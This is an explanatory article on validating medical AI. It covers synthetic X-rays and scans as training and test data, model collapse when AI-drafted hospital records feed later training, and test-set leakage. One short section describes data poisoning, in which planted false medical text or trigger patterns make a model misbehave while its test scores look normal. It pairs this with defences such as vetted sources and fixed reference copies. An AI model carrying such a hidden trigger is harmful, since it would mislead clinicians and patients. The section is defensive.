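Synthetic cases can balance a data set, and they let a developer vary one thing at a time, such as the patient's age, while the disease stays the same. They can't add facts about the disease that aren't already in the generator or its prompts.

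Suppose a generator has trained on 5,000 chest X-rays, of which three show a rare fungal pneumonia, all in the upper part of the lung. If the developer asks for 1,000 more examples, the generator will produce variations on those three. The training set will appear to contain 1,003 cases, but all its information about the disease will come from three people. If the disease affects the lower part of the lung in 40% of real patients, the new images won't show it there.

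General-purpose generators have trained on far more pictures, so they may add something the developer's own X-rays lack. But that addition may be a stereotype, and nobody outside the company that made the generator can trace its source. Peng and colleagues warn that a prompt for an older person's neck arteries can produce large plaques or severe narrowing that nobody asked for. A model trained on such images could learn that old arteries are always diseased. The team therefore told the generator to avoid stereotypical depictions of severe plaque.

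Sometimes a doctor can supply the missing facts. An expert rated the plausibility of the team's generated CT scans at an average of 4.92 out of 5 for healthy kidneys but only 3.40 for kidneys with stones, partly because some stones were too round. When the team turned the expert's comments on ten poor images into editing instructions, the images' average score rose from 3.10 to 4.30.

Other faults are harder to correct. Doppler ultrasound images show both an artery and the speed of the blood in it. In generated images, each part was recognisable on its own, but the blood speed didn't always match the narrowing of the artery the way it would in a real patient.

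### Training on generated images alone

Peng and colleagues tested whether a model trained without any real examples of a disease could recognise it in real patients. For each of three diseases, they generated 300 images, half of which showed the disease. They used 220 for training, 30 for tuning and 50 for an internal test, then tested the models on real images. For pneumonia and kidney stones, they trained a comparison model on the same number of real images. For retinal detachment, in which the light-sensitive layer comes away from the back of the eye, the comparison was VisionFM, a large foundation model for eye images.

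| Disease and real test set | AUROC, generated training images | AUROC, comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, RSNA | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones, CT-Kidney | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public set | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private cohort | 0.663 | 0.628 |

Three hundred images from a general-purpose generator were enough to train a working pneumonia classifier, but classifiers trained on real images scored higher in all three size-matched comparisons.

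None of those differences was statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but that doesn't show that generated images are as good as real ones. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval is 0.600 to 0.823 for generated training images and 0.602 to 0.897 for real ones. If the two results are treated as independent, the true difference could be from 0.22 in favour of real images to 0.15 in favour of generated ones. For the RSNA X-rays, the same rough calculation gives a range from 0.07 in favour of real images to less than 0.01 in favour of generated ones.

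To demonstrate equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, say 0.02, and then show that the whole range of plausible losses is smaller. Peng and colleagues point out that they didn't design their study to do this.

Two other choices favoured the generated images. The comparison model trained on only 220 real X-rays, to match the number of generated ones, but a developer with access to CheXpert, the collection they came from, would use far more. The RSNA test also left out abnormal X-rays that showed no white patches, so the models didn't have to distinguish pneumonia from many of the conditions that resemble it.

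The images also needed cropping. Nano Banana put a watermark on every image, and most of its X-rays showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should, so the team removed the bottom 30% of each image. Without cropping, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.643 on the Chest X-Ray set, but only from 0.877 to 0.865 on RSNA. Cropping made no significant difference for retinal detachment. A developer who tested the uncropped images only on RSNA would have missed the problem.

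### Why the retinal result fell

The model for retinal detachment scored 0.963 on a public set of photographs and 0.663 on a private cohort of 141. The private photographs may be harder to read. Peng and colleagues consider this the more likely explanation for the drop, and VisionFM's score also fell, from 0.937 to 0.628.

However, Nano Banana's training data may also have included the public test photographs, which would give a classifier trained on its output an unfair advantage on that test. The developer can't detect this form of data leakage by comparing file names, because the test images themselves are not in the training folder. Difficulty and leakage could both have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Images from a private cohort are much less likely to be in the generator's training data, so the private result is the better guide to performance in new patients.

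### Calibration and clinical benefit

Models trained on generated pneumonia images were better calibrated, but not on the RSNA set, where models trained on real images generally did better. So a developer can't assume that better calibration will carry over to another hospital.

The same reversal appeared in net benefit, which weighs the patients a model correctly flags against its false alarms:

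net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk above which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each real case, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a real case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 80 of them and 180 healthy people. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 ÷ 9, or 0.06. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 ÷ 9, or zero. A model that overestimates risk flags too many people at the doctor's threshold, which lowers its net benefit even if its AUROC is excellent.

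Generated training sets make overestimates more likely if the developer asks for equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Half of the generated retinal photographs showed a detachment, compared with 11% of the public test photographs.

### Adding generated images for a thin subgroup

Most developers have some real images and want more of a particular kind. Peng and colleagues tested adding generated images to the training data for a model that estimates age group from ultrasound images of the neck arteries. Their real data, from the Human Phenotype Project, had relatively few people under 45 or over 59, so they added 120 generated images for each of these groups to about 7,100 real training images. The AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.777 for the younger group and from 0.790 to 0.814 for the older one. Adding images for the younger group alone gave the best overall result, 0.747 compared with 0.719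 for real data only.

A larger training set of any kind might have helped, so the team also ran a size-matched control, replacing 240 real images from the two groups with 240 generated ones. The overall AUROC was 0.729, about the same as before, and the researchers concluded that the larger number of images couldn't fully explain the earlier gains. The control is weaker than it looks, though, because the 240 images made up about 3% of the training set and 9% of each group. The model might have done equally well if the team had removed them and added nothing.

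The team then applied the models to 633 people in Cyprus and picked out those whose arteries looked old or young for their age. Blood glucose was significantly higher in the "old" group with the augmented model (p < 0.01) but not with the original model (p = 0.428). This is suggestive, but one significant and one non-significant result don't prove that the models differ, and the team had compared several measurements.

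A second experiment shows how hard it is to know why synthetic images help. The team added 100 generated images, mainly of thin people, to the training data for a model that estimates body mass index. The model's average error fell slightly, from 1.85 to 1.80 points. But when an ultrasound expert tried to pick the person with the higher index in 50 pairs of generated images, the expert chose correctly in 18 pairs, chose incorrectly in 16 and was undecided in 16. The images apparently contained little visible information about body mass, so the researchers couldn't say what the model had learned from them.

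### When more synthetic data helps and when it harms

Other studies differ on the best amount. *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025) added increasing numbers of synthetic images to the training set of a model that finds abnormal tissue in the voice box. Performance on both internal and external test images peaked when the synthetic images added 10% to the training set. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) added up to 565,000 synthetic X-rays from RoentGen-v2 to about 66,000 real ones, which improved results on most of the external data sets. Training on synthetic X-rays alone gave a marginally lower AUROC than training on real ones when the test images came from the same source as the real training set.

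Replacing real images with synthetic ones is riskier than adding synthetic images to a real set. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), adding synthetic pictures of early embryos to a large real set improved a grading model. Accuracy fell significantly when more than 60% of the real pictures were replaced, with every generator tested.

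Synthetic data may do the most damage when developers have few real cases, which is why many of them turn to it. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added the same 40,000 synthetic scan slices to real training sets of between 500 and 58,499 slices. The synthetic slices made the classifier worse when there were only 500 real ones, and began to help at about 20,000. With 40,000 real slices, the average score across ten patient groups rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and the score in the worst group rose from 0.17 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

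The likely reason is that synthetic images differ from real ones in small, consistent ways. With 80 synthetic slices for each real one, the model learns mostly from the generator's version of the disease, which the real slices can correct when the numbers are equal. The experiment doesn't rule out adding some synthetic slices to a set of 500 real ones, because 50 or 500 might have helped even though 40,000 did harm.

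The worst group's improved score of 0.31 is still poor. A developer could truthfully report that synthetic data had nearly doubled the score, even though no clinic should use the model for those patients.

Results were also mixed before diffusion models became common. According to *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025), Frid-Adar and colleagues found in 2018 that synthetic images improved a classifier of liver lesions after ordinary augmentation (making altered copies of real images) had stopped helping, but the gains shrank as they added more synthetic images. In 2022 Anderson and colleagues found that synthetic images improved models for outlining structures only up to a certain ratio of synthetic to real images.

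### Judging the images themselves

Checking whether synthetic images look real can't replace this testing. In the voice-box study, throat specialists could hardly tell synthetic images from real ones (AUROC 0.507), yet the benefit still peaked at 10%. A clinician separated Nano Banana's chest X-rays from real ones with 76% accuracy, but those X-rays still trained a working classifier.

In *Beyond Fidelity*, FDA scientists Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) propose a broader check, a software tool called ScoreCard based on seven criteria. It measures whether synthetic images resemble real ones, cover the same range, are anatomically plausible and come with the necessary details, and whether those details are equally complete for different groups of patients. The developer still has to document how the images were made and make sure that they comply with the law, since the tool does neither.

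These checks found faults that a glance at the images would miss. In a set of 160 synthetic pathology images, the image features matched those of real images fairly well, but 44% of the accompanying details were missing, compared with 12% in the real set. A developer couldn't have checked subgroups properly with so many details missing.

The tool's worst result came from simulated CT scans of the head. The team made 1,000 scans showing the arteries, all variations on one digital head, and compared their brightness with that of 1,800 real scans. On one measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated scans scored 0.03. They formed a tight cluster, while the real patients and scanners varied widely. Exact labels for tumours or bulging arteries don't help much if the heads in the scans are nearly identical.

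ScoreCard has no pass mark, because the acceptable difference depends on what the images are for. The researchers are still investigating whether sets with better scores produce better diagnostic models. The article doesn't necessarily represent FDA's official position.

### Copies of real patients

Developers often choose synthetic data to protect privacy, but a generator can overfit, as a classifier does when it trains for too long, and reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. The risk is highest when the training set is small, contains duplicates or has only one patient of a certain kind. For example, if the training set includes only one 92-year-old woman with a rare tumour, a developer who requests an image of such a patient may get one that closely resembles hers.

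To look for copies, the developer can measure how far each synthetic image is from the nearest image in the generator's training set, then do the same for real images from patients who weren't in that set. If 1% of these real images come within a certain distance of a training image but 8% of the synthetic images do, the generator is probably copying, and someone should compare the closest pairs by eye. This check requires the generator's training images, so a developer who uses a general-purpose generator can't carry it out fully.

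Copying also undermines testing. If a generator has trained on the test patients' data, or edited their images to make new ones, its output carries information about them into the training set. The developer should split the patients into training and test groups before training a generator, give it only the training group, and keep every synthetic version of a patient's image in the same group as the original.

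Synthetic data may still be subject to data protection law. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* says that developers and regulators have questioned how far artificial records made from real patients' data remain personal data. The foundation, a British health policy organisation, studied the question in 2023 for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom.

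Adding random noise while a generator trains makes it harder to recognise any one patient in the output, but it also blurs the relationships that a diagnostic model needs. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of an expert group that the MHRA and the foundation convened. The group recommends putting accuracy first when the data support a medical device, and protecting privacy by restricting who can use the data. A hospital would then have to guard a synthetic data set much as it guards a real one, which removes part of the reason for making it.

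### Synthetic test cases

Developers can also use synthetic images to find out how a finished model fails. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to remove labels and side markers from 200 real chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia. A classifier's AUROC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, so the classifier probably wasn't using the markers as a shortcut. They then added a small calcified spot, usually a harmless scar, to the normal X-rays only. The AUROC fell to 0.957, and the classifier's average probability of "normal" for those X-rays fell from 0.754 to 0.721.

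The team also edited photographs of the retina. Adding a moderate pattern of visible blood vessels and pigment, which also occurs in healthy eyes, reduced the average probability VisionFM gave the correct disease from 0.996 to 0.822 in one condition and from 0.983 to 0.857 in another. A milder version of the pattern had almost no effect on either.

No hospital archive contains the same patient's X-ray with and without a scar, so developers can use edited images to test things they can't test with real ones. But editing may change more than the developer intended. In the scar experiment, the classifier could have reacted to another trace the generator left in the normal X-rays. A careful tester would also edit the normal X-rays without adding a scar and check that the scores stayed the same.

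Another argument for synthetic test cases is that a simulated lesion's label is known with certainty, so the reference standard can't be wrong. Developers can also simulate dangerous situations that are too rare to collect, and create new cases that no foundation model has trained on. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that the consultancy's representative proposed in 2024 that software generate test cases suited to each hospital and check a device against them every night. Innolitics sells help with testing and regulatory applications, so it has a financial interest in the idea.

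Peng and colleagues' results illustrate the main argument against testing on synthetic images. Their pneumonia classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 on the 50 generated X-rays held out for the internal test, but 0.877 and 0.792 on real X-rays. The training and test images came from the same generator, so the test measured how well the classifier had learned that generator's depiction of pneumonia. Test images from a different generator would make the test more independent, but they could still omit the same unusual cases.

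Synthetic tests are therefore better at revealing faults than at proving accuracy. A model that misses a simulated tumour doctors agree is clear and realistic has a fault to fix, but finding all 1,000 simulated tumours in a test doesn't show what share of tumours it will find in patients.

### What regulators have said

In its draft guidance of January 2025, FDA asks manufacturers to describe any synthetic data in an application, whether used for training or testing, and to explain comprehensively how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. The draft does not forbid synthetic test data or specify how much real data must accompany them. It recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, which is hard to apply to synthetic patients because they never attended a site. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance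 on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising the draft is among FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that themselves use generative AI. Innolitics reports that one of its ideas is to test such devices retrospectively on real patients' data, supplemented with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. The paper also warns that public test sets may have leaked into the training data of large models. But FDA's web page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency expects.

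FDA's scientists are more openly enthusiastic. Citeline's *Synthetic Data Has A Future As A Regulatory Science Tool* reports the director of the agency's engineering laboratories as saying that artificial data can improve the quantity and quality of data sets. The agency also lists simulated breast-imaging tools in its research catalogue for developers, but that doesn't mean it will accept their output as proof that a particular device works.

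Reich and colleagues, the British expert group, write that evidence for regulators should rarely consist only of synthetic data, and that reliance on it should generally decrease as the device's risk increases. They distinguish four levels of reliance, from adding some synthetic data to an already large real data set to using almost nothing but synthetic data. They consider synthetic cases useful for testing rare and extreme situations, and suggest that manufacturers who relied heavily on synthetic data before a device went on sale collect extra evidence afterwards. These are the group's considerations, not official MHRA guidance. They cover tables of patient data, not images, so they apply to the pneumonia model only by analogy.

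The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions synthetic data mainly as an alternative to sensitive personal data. For example, a developer may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. That provision concerns privacy and doesn't settle whether synthetic patients can count as evidence that a diagnostic device is accurate.

### A procedure for the decision

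The developer of the pneumonia model should start by writing down what the real data lack and whether the generator could plausibly supply it. If the gap is X-rays from portable machines, a simulator that reproduces those machines may help. If it is an unusual form of pneumonia that hardly appears in the generator's training data, the developer needs data from more patients.

Next, the developer trains the best possible baseline model on real X-rays alone, using ordinary augmentation such as slight rotation and giving more weight to groups with few images. Without this baseline, the developer may credit synthetic images with an improvement that a simpler method would have achieved.

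Then comes a set of comparisons. With 7,000 real training X-rays and 700 synthetic ones, the developer could train five versions.

| Training set | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 7,000 real | The baseline |
| 7,000 real + 700 repeated real | The effect of a larger file alone |
| 7,000 real + 700 synthetic | The effect of adding synthetic images |
| 6,300 real | The cost of losing 700 real images |
| 6,300 real + 700 synthetic | How much of that loss synthetic images make up |

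Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.900, the version with 6,300 real X-rays has 0.890, and the version with synthetic replacements has 0.896. The synthetic images have then recovered 60% of the lost performance. The developer should train each version several times from different random starting points, because a gap of 0.006 is not evidence of a benefit if repeated runs of the same version differ by 0.01. It is also worth trying several amounts of synthetic data, since 10% was best in one study and an amount several times the size of the real set worked in another.

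The amount of training has to match as well. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) used the same amount of computation to train models with and without synthetic images. The paper notes that each training step on a mixture uses fewer real images, so after the same number of steps the model has gone through the real data fewer times. A developer who instead matches the number of passes through each data set gives the mixed version more training, because its data set is larger, and may mistake the effect of that extra training for a benefit of the synthetic images.

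Before the developer uses synthetic images in these comparisons, clinicians should review a random sample without seeing the labels. They should judge whether each image looks plausible and say what it shows, because a convincing X-ray of a healthy chest is useless if it is labelled "pneumonia". If they find a recurring fault, such as a missing rib or a lung that is always white in the same place, the developer should correct the prompt or the generator and start again.

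Every synthetic item also needs a permanent tag that records the generator and its version, the prompt or source image, the date and the intended label. A visible watermark isn't enough, because cropping an image for training can remove it. Developers can use the tag to withdraw a faulty batch and to exclude synthetic images when training the next generator, since repeated training on AI output makes the results less varied and less accurate.

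The developer then compares the versions on real patients in the tuning set, checking calibration and subgroup sensitivity as well as AUROC. If the synthetic images were meant to help patients over 80, a version that improves average performance but misses more pneumonia in that group has failed. If the gain is too small to distinguish from chance, the developer can leave the synthetic images out and avoid having to explain them to a regulator.

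The developer then tests the chosen version once, using only real patients' data from hospitals whose images were not used to train the classifier or, as far as they can establish, the generator. If the generator's training data are unknown, the test X-rays should be ones that have never been public.

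## Keeping AI-generated records out of later training data

A developer who generates synthetic X-rays knows which images are synthetic. AI-written text in hospital records is harder to spot, because a doctor has usually signed it and the file may not show which words came from software. New models trained on such records can reproduce the patterns and omissions of earlier ones.

### How AI drafts reach a training set

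AI writing tools have spread quickly in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals. The share using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. In 2025, 73% used software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries.

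Radiologists at a 12-hospital system in Illinois have worked from AI drafts of X-ray reports since 2023. The model, trained on the system's own records, wrote each draft within seconds of the X-ray, and a radiologist edited and signed it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 of these reports. In the median chest report, radiologists made 31 word changes per 100 words of draft, so much of the AI's text went into the record. Other radiologists, who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy.

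That is reassuring about the individual reports, but the study didn't test the effect of training a new model on them. Suppose 1,000 X-rays each show a small nodule. The AI's drafts mention 700 of the nodules, and radiologists add another 200 but miss the remaining 100. A program that extracts labels from the signed reports will mark those 100 X-rays "no nodule", and a model trained on the labels will learn that such nodules are normal. Testing the old model against the same labels would also overstate its sensitivity as 78% (700 of 900) instead of 70% (700 of 1,000).

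AI text can also add diagnoses. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unsupported "possible" diagnosis into the records of real hospital patients and asked another language model to summarise each stay. Inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness reappeared in 24.6% of summaries. Standard quality scores didn't detect the change. The experiment was imperfect, because a clinician who checked 24 cases considered only 14 of the inserted diagnoses unsupported, but 7 of those 14 still reappeared.

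### Why rare findings disappear first

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that follows when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Rare findings go first, partly by chance. If a finding occurs in a share *p* of reports, the probability that a random sample of *n* reports doesn't contain it is:

probability of absence = (1 − p)^n

If a finding appears in 0.5% of reports, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the finding can't reproduce it. Even if the first sample includes the finding and every model reproduces its frequency faithfully, any later sample of 200 can miss it. Over four rounds, counting the first, the probability of losing the finding is about 69%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) makes the same calculation for a word that occurs once in 100,000.

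Large data sets protect well against this kind of accident. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), if the models estimate frequencies in the standard way, an item that appears λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving *k* rounds. An item that appears 100 times therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving 20 rounds.

A second cause operates at any size. Developers usually set a parameter called temperature so that text generators favour likely words. At a temperature of 1, the generator chooses words according to the model's probabilities. At 0.7, a common setting, it raises the odds of each choice to the power 1 ÷ 0.7, which turns a probability of 0.5% into about 0.05%. Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 reports mention a fracture, and a single word choice decides whether a report does. Even if each new model learns the frequencies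 in the previous model's reports perfectly, the next three generated sets will contain about 104 mentions, then 4, then probably none.

### Four rounds of training on medical output

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the loop on medical data. They trained a model on real records, used it to generate a new set, trained the next model on that set alone, and continued for four rounds. Each round started from the same general-purpose model with no medical training, so any deterioration came from the data, not from repeated training of one model.

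The text came from 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 clinical notes from various specialties and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. For the X-ray reports, the team used GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The vocabulary of the generated reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth round, the reports in the sample the team checked no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, though they still mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart.

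For the mixed clinical notes, the team also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means the model predicts real text better.

| Training data | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 303 | 440 |
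| Synthetic, round 4 | 222 | 787 |

Meanwhile, the models grew more certain about their own output, so a developer who tested them only on generated text would have thought they were improving. Vocabulary size could also be misleading. When the team used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the glaucoma notes, the number of different words more than tripled, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

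Real images didn't prevent the collapse. The team trained R2GenGPT, which writes reports from X-rays, on 9,781 images. Every round of training used the real X-rays, but every model after the first was trained on generated reports. Average sensitivity for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

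Some of the paper's figures conflict. Sensitivity for pneumothorax reportedly fell from 82% to 30%, yet the share of X-rays reported as showing one rose to 95.2%, the same as the share of reports counted as normal. One of the counts may have included mentions of "no pneumothorax". Such an error couldn't explain a general decline this large, but the percentages for individual findings may be wrong.

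The output of an image generator narrowed in a similar way. The team trained it on 5,534 chest X-rays, 53% of them from men. After four rounds, software classified about 70% of the generated X-rays as male, and the apparent ages had clustered around 60.

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which round each came from. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% after one round of training on synthetic ones, and an average of 87.6% over the last two rounds. They had to change more than half the text even before any synthetic training, so the model wrote poor summaries from the start.

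### Three remedies

He and colleagues then repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports per round and tried to stop the decline by mixing in real reports, generating more synthetic ones, or filtering the mixture. The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, because collapse removes unusual cases.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports after round 4 |
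|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, growing to five times as many reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Perplexity was about 5.4 before the loop. More synthetic data raised it, but using 25% real data prevented nearly all of the increase. The reports generated with that mixture still used only 43 different words, or 93 with filtering, so the model could predict real reports far better than it could write varied ones. He and colleagues conclude from these results and similar tests on the image generator that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary. That range comes from only two models and three mixtures, so it isn't a safe threshold for other systems.

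### How close this is to a real hospital

The main experiments were a worst case. No data from new patients was added, and no doctor corrected a report before the next model was trained on it. GPT-2 wrote its X-ray reports from the single prompt "Findings:", without any patient data. R2GenGPT did have a patient's X-ray, but the team generated its reports with a search method that looks for the most probable wording, which favours stock phrases. They acknowledge that contamination may be slower in practice.

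The models were also small by current standards. It isn't clear that larger models would resist collapse better, and Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, cite research suggesting that larger models can make it worse. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, argues for precautions but accepts that the chain of events from contaminated records to missed disease is speculative and that nobody has yet observed it at scale.

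Hospitals also keep their old records, which in theory greatly limits how much error builds up. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple linear model in which each round of training adds some error. If new synthetic data replace all earlier data, every round adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing. If the developer keeps the real data and all the synthetic data, round *i* adds at most about 1/i² of that amount, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the error from a single round of replacement.

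| Data used in each round | Error after 4 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 4 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic data only, but more each round | about 2.1 | about 5.2 |
| Real data and all earlier synthetic data | at most 1.4 | at most 1.6 |

Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but not when they were trained on both. An older kind of image generator, trained on photographs of faces, still got worse when the real photographs were kept, but more slowly. The generated faces still varied by gender but lost details such as glasses. In medicine, the lost detail could be a rare disease, and its loss might barely change the average error.

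Other researchers are less optimistic about mixtures. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, but a model's error can stay within a limit even when extra data no longer improves the model.

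Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, came closer to real conditions by adding new human-written text at each stage, while the real share of the training data fell from 100% to about 15%. The models did not reliably collapse in fewer than six stages. The researchers delayed collapse by having the training program ignore words the model already predicted with great confidence, which let the models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

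Sudden model collapse therefore looks unlikely at a hospital that keeps its old records and has doctors correct new ones. A gradual loss of rare findings is more plausible and harder to notice.

### Falsehoods that someone has planted

Scraped medical text can also contain false statements planted to influence a model, which is called data poisoning. Xie and Hu distinguish poisoning from model collapse because an attacker chooses the error, and because poisoning affects classifiers as well as generators. Models trained on public data of uncertain origin are particularly vulnerable. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, so a good overall test score doesn't rule out an attack.

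A developer also cannot rely on another language model to screen the text. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* cites tests in which leading models accepted and elaborated on invented medical claims written in a confident clinical style. A better defence is to take text only from identified publishers and hospitals, keep a fixed copy so that later alterations can be detected, and compare medical claims with a trusted reference work. Clinicians can then review the claims that have no match.

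### Marking, verifying and storing records

The hospital's software should mark AI-drafted text automatically, as Shih recommends, so that doctors have no extra work. The mark should include the model, its version and the date, like the tag on a synthetic image. The Illinois system also stored both the draft and the signed report, so a developer could work out which words a radiologist had changed. Keeping both versions is safer than relying on a mark alone, which can disappear when someone copies text into another note. Adapting older record systems will be expensive, and leaving out AI-assisted entries reduces the amount of training data.

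A signature shows that a doctor accepted the text, but not that the doctor reached the diagnosis independently. The record should therefore show who verified the finding, whether that person read the X-ray before seeing the draft, and whether a biopsy, scan or later illness confirmed it. A proposal by He and colleagues would have clinicians attest to AI-written documents that go to patients. Shih warns that busy staff may treat verification as a formality.

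Hospitals also need a dated store of human-verified data, starting with the records from before they introduced AI drafting. Old records become less representative over time and carry the biases of the people who wrote them, so the hospital has to keep adding to the store and checking whom it represents. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year could have radiologists read a random 2% without an AI draft. In Huang and colleagues' study, drafts saved about 29 seconds per report, so reading those 2,000 X-rays without drafts would take roughly 16 extra hours a year. The sample would include only about ten cases of a finding present in 0.5% of X-rays, so the hospital should also add every rare case that other evidence confirms.

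A developer can train on some AI-assisted reports if it knows what share of the training data they make up and keeps enough human-verified data in the set. Test labels should come from the human-verified store or from independent evidence.

Developers can also use the store to check whether a new version still detects rare findings. If the old version detects 85 of 100 confirmed fractures and the new one detects 70 of the same 100, the developer should keep the old version and look for the cause. Counting fractures in routine reports is less conclusive, because the number can also fall when the hospital's patients change. Xie and Hu also suggest watching for less varied wording, but a model can lose diagnoses while its vocabulary grows, as happened with the glaucoma notes.

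## Validating the model before release

A model that fits its training data well may still fail on new patients, so the developer tests it on patients whose data weren't used to develop it, checks whether it relies on shortcuts, and then studies what happens when doctors use it. The test set comes first because a flaw in it can make every later result look too good.

### Separating the test patients

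The developer should keep all of a patient's images in the same group. The developer should also keep every patient from at least one hospital out of training, so that the model can't benefit from having been trained on images from that hospital's machines.

A model's test accuracy can be misleadingly high when the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a model is right for 80% of new patients, and 1,000 patients each have two chest X-rays, taken a few days apart, with the same diagnosis both times. The developer ignores patient numbers and randomly assigns 1,600 of the 2,000 X-rays to training. For about 320 of the 400 test X-rays, the same patient's other X-ray will be in the training set. If the model recognises half of these patients and repeats the diagnosis it memorised, it will get those 160 X-rays right. At 80% accuracy on the other 240, it will get about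 192 right, for a test score of 88%.

| Test X-rays | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient in training, recognised | 160 | 160 |
| Patient in training, not recognised | 160 | 128 |
| Patient not in training | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 400 | 352 |

The model's accuracy appears to be 88%, but it will still be right for only 80% of new patients.

The overlap between training and test patients is almost total when each patient contributes many images, as in an MRI scan. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined public collections of brain scans on which tumour classifiers routinely report accuracies above 98%. Part of the most widely used collection came from an older release with 3,064 images of 233 patients. The Kaggle copy had lost the patient numbers, so the team recovered them by matching its images to the originals. They could trace 201 of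 the 1,600 test images, and 192 of these (95.5%) showed a patient who was also in the training set.

Another problem is that the same file can appear in several public collections. The team found near-copies of 460 of the 1,600 test images in the training set. They also found that 83% of a second collection, which a researcher might use as an outside test, was already in the first. Removing the overlap left only 559 of its 3,264 images.

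To find copies among the medical images, the team shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and calculated the correlation between each test image and each training image. They treated a correlation of at least 0.98 as a match. A common but cruder method, which compares strings of ones and zeros, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates.

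When the team deleted the 460 copies and retested nine networks, the average score rose by about 0.009. Leaked images therefore don't always inflate a score, and in this case the networks may have had easier cues to use than memorized images. But other images of the same patients remained in the test set, so the stable score doesn't show how much the repeated patients mattered or prove that the test set is sound.

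### Freezing the model

Before opening the test set, the developer freezes the model, the image preparation steps and the threshold for a positive result. The developer also records the main measure, the subgroups and the lowest acceptable result in a written plan. Storing a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file, can help the developer detect any later change to that file.

This prevents people from choosing the luckiest result. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.80 and chance typically moves a test result by 0.02 in either direction. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and reports the best, the reported AUROC will be about 0.84 on average.

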